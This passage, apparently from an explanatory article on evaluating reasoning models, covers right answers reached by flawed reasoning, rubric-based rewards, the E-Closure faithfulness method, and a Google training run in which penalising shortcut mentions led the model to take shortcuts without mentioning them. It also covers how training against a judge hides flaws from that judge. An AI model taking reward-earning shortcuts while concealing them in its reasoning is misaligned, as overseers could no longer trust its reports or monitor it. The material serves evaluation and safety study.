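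The models answered 117 problems correctly (80.1%), but only 58 solutions had sound reasoning (39.7%). On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, they got 13 of 31 answers right, but none of their solutions had sound reasoning. The gap may have been so wide there because Olympiad problems often have a short answer that is easy to guess from small cases but hard to prove.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) classified the flaws in more detail in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on answers alone, and four annotators studied its faulty solutions that still reached right answers.

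| Flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Divides by *x* without checking that *x* isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Tests *n* = 1, 2 and 3 and concludes that a rule always holds | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writes the right value after steps that don't lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
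| Harmless error | Finds −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

In one of their longer examples, the model reaches the right answer by coincidence. A point goes through six rounds, each consisting of a reflection, a shift and another reflection, and the model must work back from the end to the start. It mistakes each of the three operations for a whole round, so it undoes only two rounds instead of six. The answer is still right because two rounds bring any point back to where it was, and so do six.

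The flaws vary in seriousness. Many teachers would forgive the missing check on *x*, but a solution with a miracle step contains no argument for its answer. Mang and colleagues suspect that the model often remembers the answer in such cases. To test this, they made it answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. The right one was among them for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps and 63% of those whose solutions had other flaws.

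This shows that the model had some access to the answer before it reasoned, but the answer's presence among 64 candidates is weak evidence that the model remembered it. For a problem whose answer is 809, the candidates included 807, 808, 809 and 810, which looks more like estimation than recall. Mang and colleagues describe the link with memory as a correlation.

Stronger models make these mistakes too. Mang and colleagues chose 32 questions on which the small model had used flawed reasoning every time it answered correctly. The reasoning was also flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The rates are probably lower on ordinary questions, since these had already proved easy to get right with bad reasoning.

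None of this contradicts Wen and colleagues' main finding, which was that a model reasoned better after training than before. Guo and colleagues measured only trained models, so their figures show how much bad reasoning remained but can't show that the rewards caused it. Even in Wen and colleagues' results, a median of three in ten right answers had faulty reasoning. The disagreement is over whether rewarding right answers teaches models to take shortcuts, as Guo and colleagues suggest. On average it seems to do the opposite, though a shortcut that reliably produces right answers could still become more common.

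The effect on faithfulness is less predictable. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) examined reports that traces begin to reflect a model's computation more accurately early in this kind of training. They found that this improvement occurred only with some training data, and that the diversity of the data was critical.

### Rewarding the whole solution

Mang and colleagues addressed the problem by replacing the reward for a right answer with a mark out of ten for the whole solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro first wrote a marking scheme, or rubric, for each problem. The rubrics had to be fair to any valid method and targeted the known flaws, for example by requiring an explicit link between steps. Gemini then marked a range of solutions, and a small model trained to imitate its marks supplied the rewards.

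They trained two copies of Qwen3-4B on the same 9,000 or so problems, one with each kind of reward, and gave both 1,024 attempts at the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

| | Right answer at least once | Right answer with sound reasoning at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for answers | 57.9% | 26.7% |
| Rewarded by rubric | 83.9% | 62.6% |

Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 across the four sets of test problems, and neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113. Harmless errors rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer solutions, since these offer more chances for small slips. That increase seems worth accepting for the drop in the other two kinds of error.

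The second column probably overstates how well both models did. Gemini judged which solutions were sound, and with 1,024 attempts it had many chances to make a mistake. If Gemini wrongly accepted 5% of flawed solutions, and a model produced 50 flawed solutions with the right answer to one problem, Gemini would accept at least one of them about 92% of the time, assuming its mistakes were independent.

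The comparison also gave one model an advantage unrelated to rubrics. Its rewards drew on the judgement of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, while the other model's rewards drew only on a list of answers. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate this advantage from the effect of the rubrics.

Gemini wrote the rubrics, marked the examples and judged the results. That could have favoured the rubric-trained model, so Mang and colleagues compared Gemini's verdicts with those of human experts. The two agreed well (an F1 of 0.90), and Gemini's verdicts did not favour the rubric-trained model. The small model that supplied the rewards was less accurate, and 17.6% of the solutions it gave ten out of ten were flawed.

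### Training a trace to follow the text

E-Closure, a method that Chu and colleagues developed for multi-hop questions, works without rewards. The model learns from written examples, each of which comes with altered versions. For the Nabbes question, the training would work roughly as follows:

1. Change Exeter College to Merton College in the text. The first step that depends on this sentence must change too.
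2. Ask where the author was born instead of where he was educated. The whole trace must change.
3. Replace the trace with one that leads to Merton College, but leave the original text in place. The answer must become "Merton College".

For each pair, training pushes the model to assign a higher probability to the matching version than to the other, and to reverse that preference when the input changes back. A model that always favours "Exeter College" can't meet this requirement.

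Chu and colleagues applied the method to the three models whose written reasoning they had checked earlier, using the same 866 questions. The table gives averages, some calculated from the published scores. A trace counts as reliable if it passes all three of the researchers' checks, and the last column gives the local-global gap.

| Training | Right answers | Reliable traces | Supported steps, insufficient whole |
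|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 70.0% | 5.4% |
| Original examples | 87.8% | 81.9% | 10.7% |
| Original and altered examples | 88.7% | 83.1% | 10.4% |
| Same, with preferences between whole responses | 90.5% | 81.2% | 11.6% |
| E-Closure | 92.8% | 89.0% | 6.2% |

E-Closure did best among the trained versions, but about two thirds of its gain in reliable traces came from training on the original and altered examples alone. The three links account for the remaining six points. When Chu and colleagues removed any one link in tests on Qwen3-8B, the share of reliable traces fell by four to six points.

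The last column rose from 5.4% to 6.2% mostly because far more traces had support for every step after training, and only those traces can be counted there. The share of them that failed as a whole fell from about 7.2% to 6.5%. MuSiQue remained the hardest dataset, with reliable traces for 66% to 79% of questions, depending on the model.

The 89.0% may be a few points too high. GPT-5.6 Sol helped build the training examples and graded the results, although it had missed many of the unsound traces that people found in fine-tuned models. The training questions also came from the same three datasets as the test questions, so the models may have learned patterns that don't apply to other texts.

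A side effect of the third link is that the E-Closure models learned to follow a trace even when the text contradicted it. In a separate test on questions held back from training, they preferred the answer that matched the trace in every pair, compared with about 75% for the untrained models, even though the text still supported the original answer. Their answers therefore depended heavily on the trace, which is one part of faithfulness, but a misreading early in the trace could also carry through to the answer more easily.

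### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Pressure on written reasoning can also make it less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The run didn't contribute to any released model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures from it.

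Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number that went unmentioned roughly quadrupled. Anyone monitoring only the words would have concluded that the model was behaving much better.

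In a comparable run where the penalty didn't cover the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. This supports the explanation that the penalty caused the model's silence about them. Two small runs aren't enough to estimate how large the effect would be elsewhere, but Google gives the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

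*Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* proposes predicting such failures by checking whether a reward conflicts with transparent reasoning. In one example, a model must track coin flips while a penalty discourages long traces, and it starts using abbreviations that a reader can no longer interpret. Google's run had the same kind of conflict, since the model could earn reward by taking a shortcut but was penalized for writing about it.

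A rubric seems safer because it rewards a complete argument. But if a model already knows the answer, the highest mark would still go to a polished derivation that the model didn't need. Mang and colleagues measured whether solutions were valid, so their measure would count a valid derivation of this kind as a success.

### Questions to ask about training

Before trusting a score on reasoning, a tester should therefore ask whether any reward or penalty in training depended on the reasoning trace. If none did, the trace may be untidy or full of gaps, but training did not directly reward making it look good. If one did, the tester needs to know what was rewarded or penalized, which judge or rubric was used, and whether the model could score better by changing only the trace's wording. The tester should also check whether the training included the test's questions or others from the same dataset.

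The choice of judge for training matters most when the tester plans to use the same judge. Suppose 40 of 100 solutions are flawed and the judge catches 32 of them. Training against that judge might remove 30 of the flaws it can catch and leave the 8 it can't. The judge would then flag 2% of solutions, although 10% were flawed. Its detection rate would have dropped from 80% to 20% without any change in the judge, so correcting its count with the old rate would give an estimate of only 2.5%. The underestimate would be larger if the model also learned to produce more of the flaws that the judge misses.

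The separate check should be able to detect errors that the reward misses. A second judge model may miss the same errors as the first, so people should grade a fresh sample of the trained model's solutions. Tests of behaviour also need replacing once models are trained to pass them. After E-Closure, for example, altering the trace will almost certainly change the answer, because the model was trained to respond that way. A planted hint or a new kind of change to the text would reveal more. If the developer doesn't disclose how it trained the model, the tester should assume that the training may have included familiar tests and rely on new ones.
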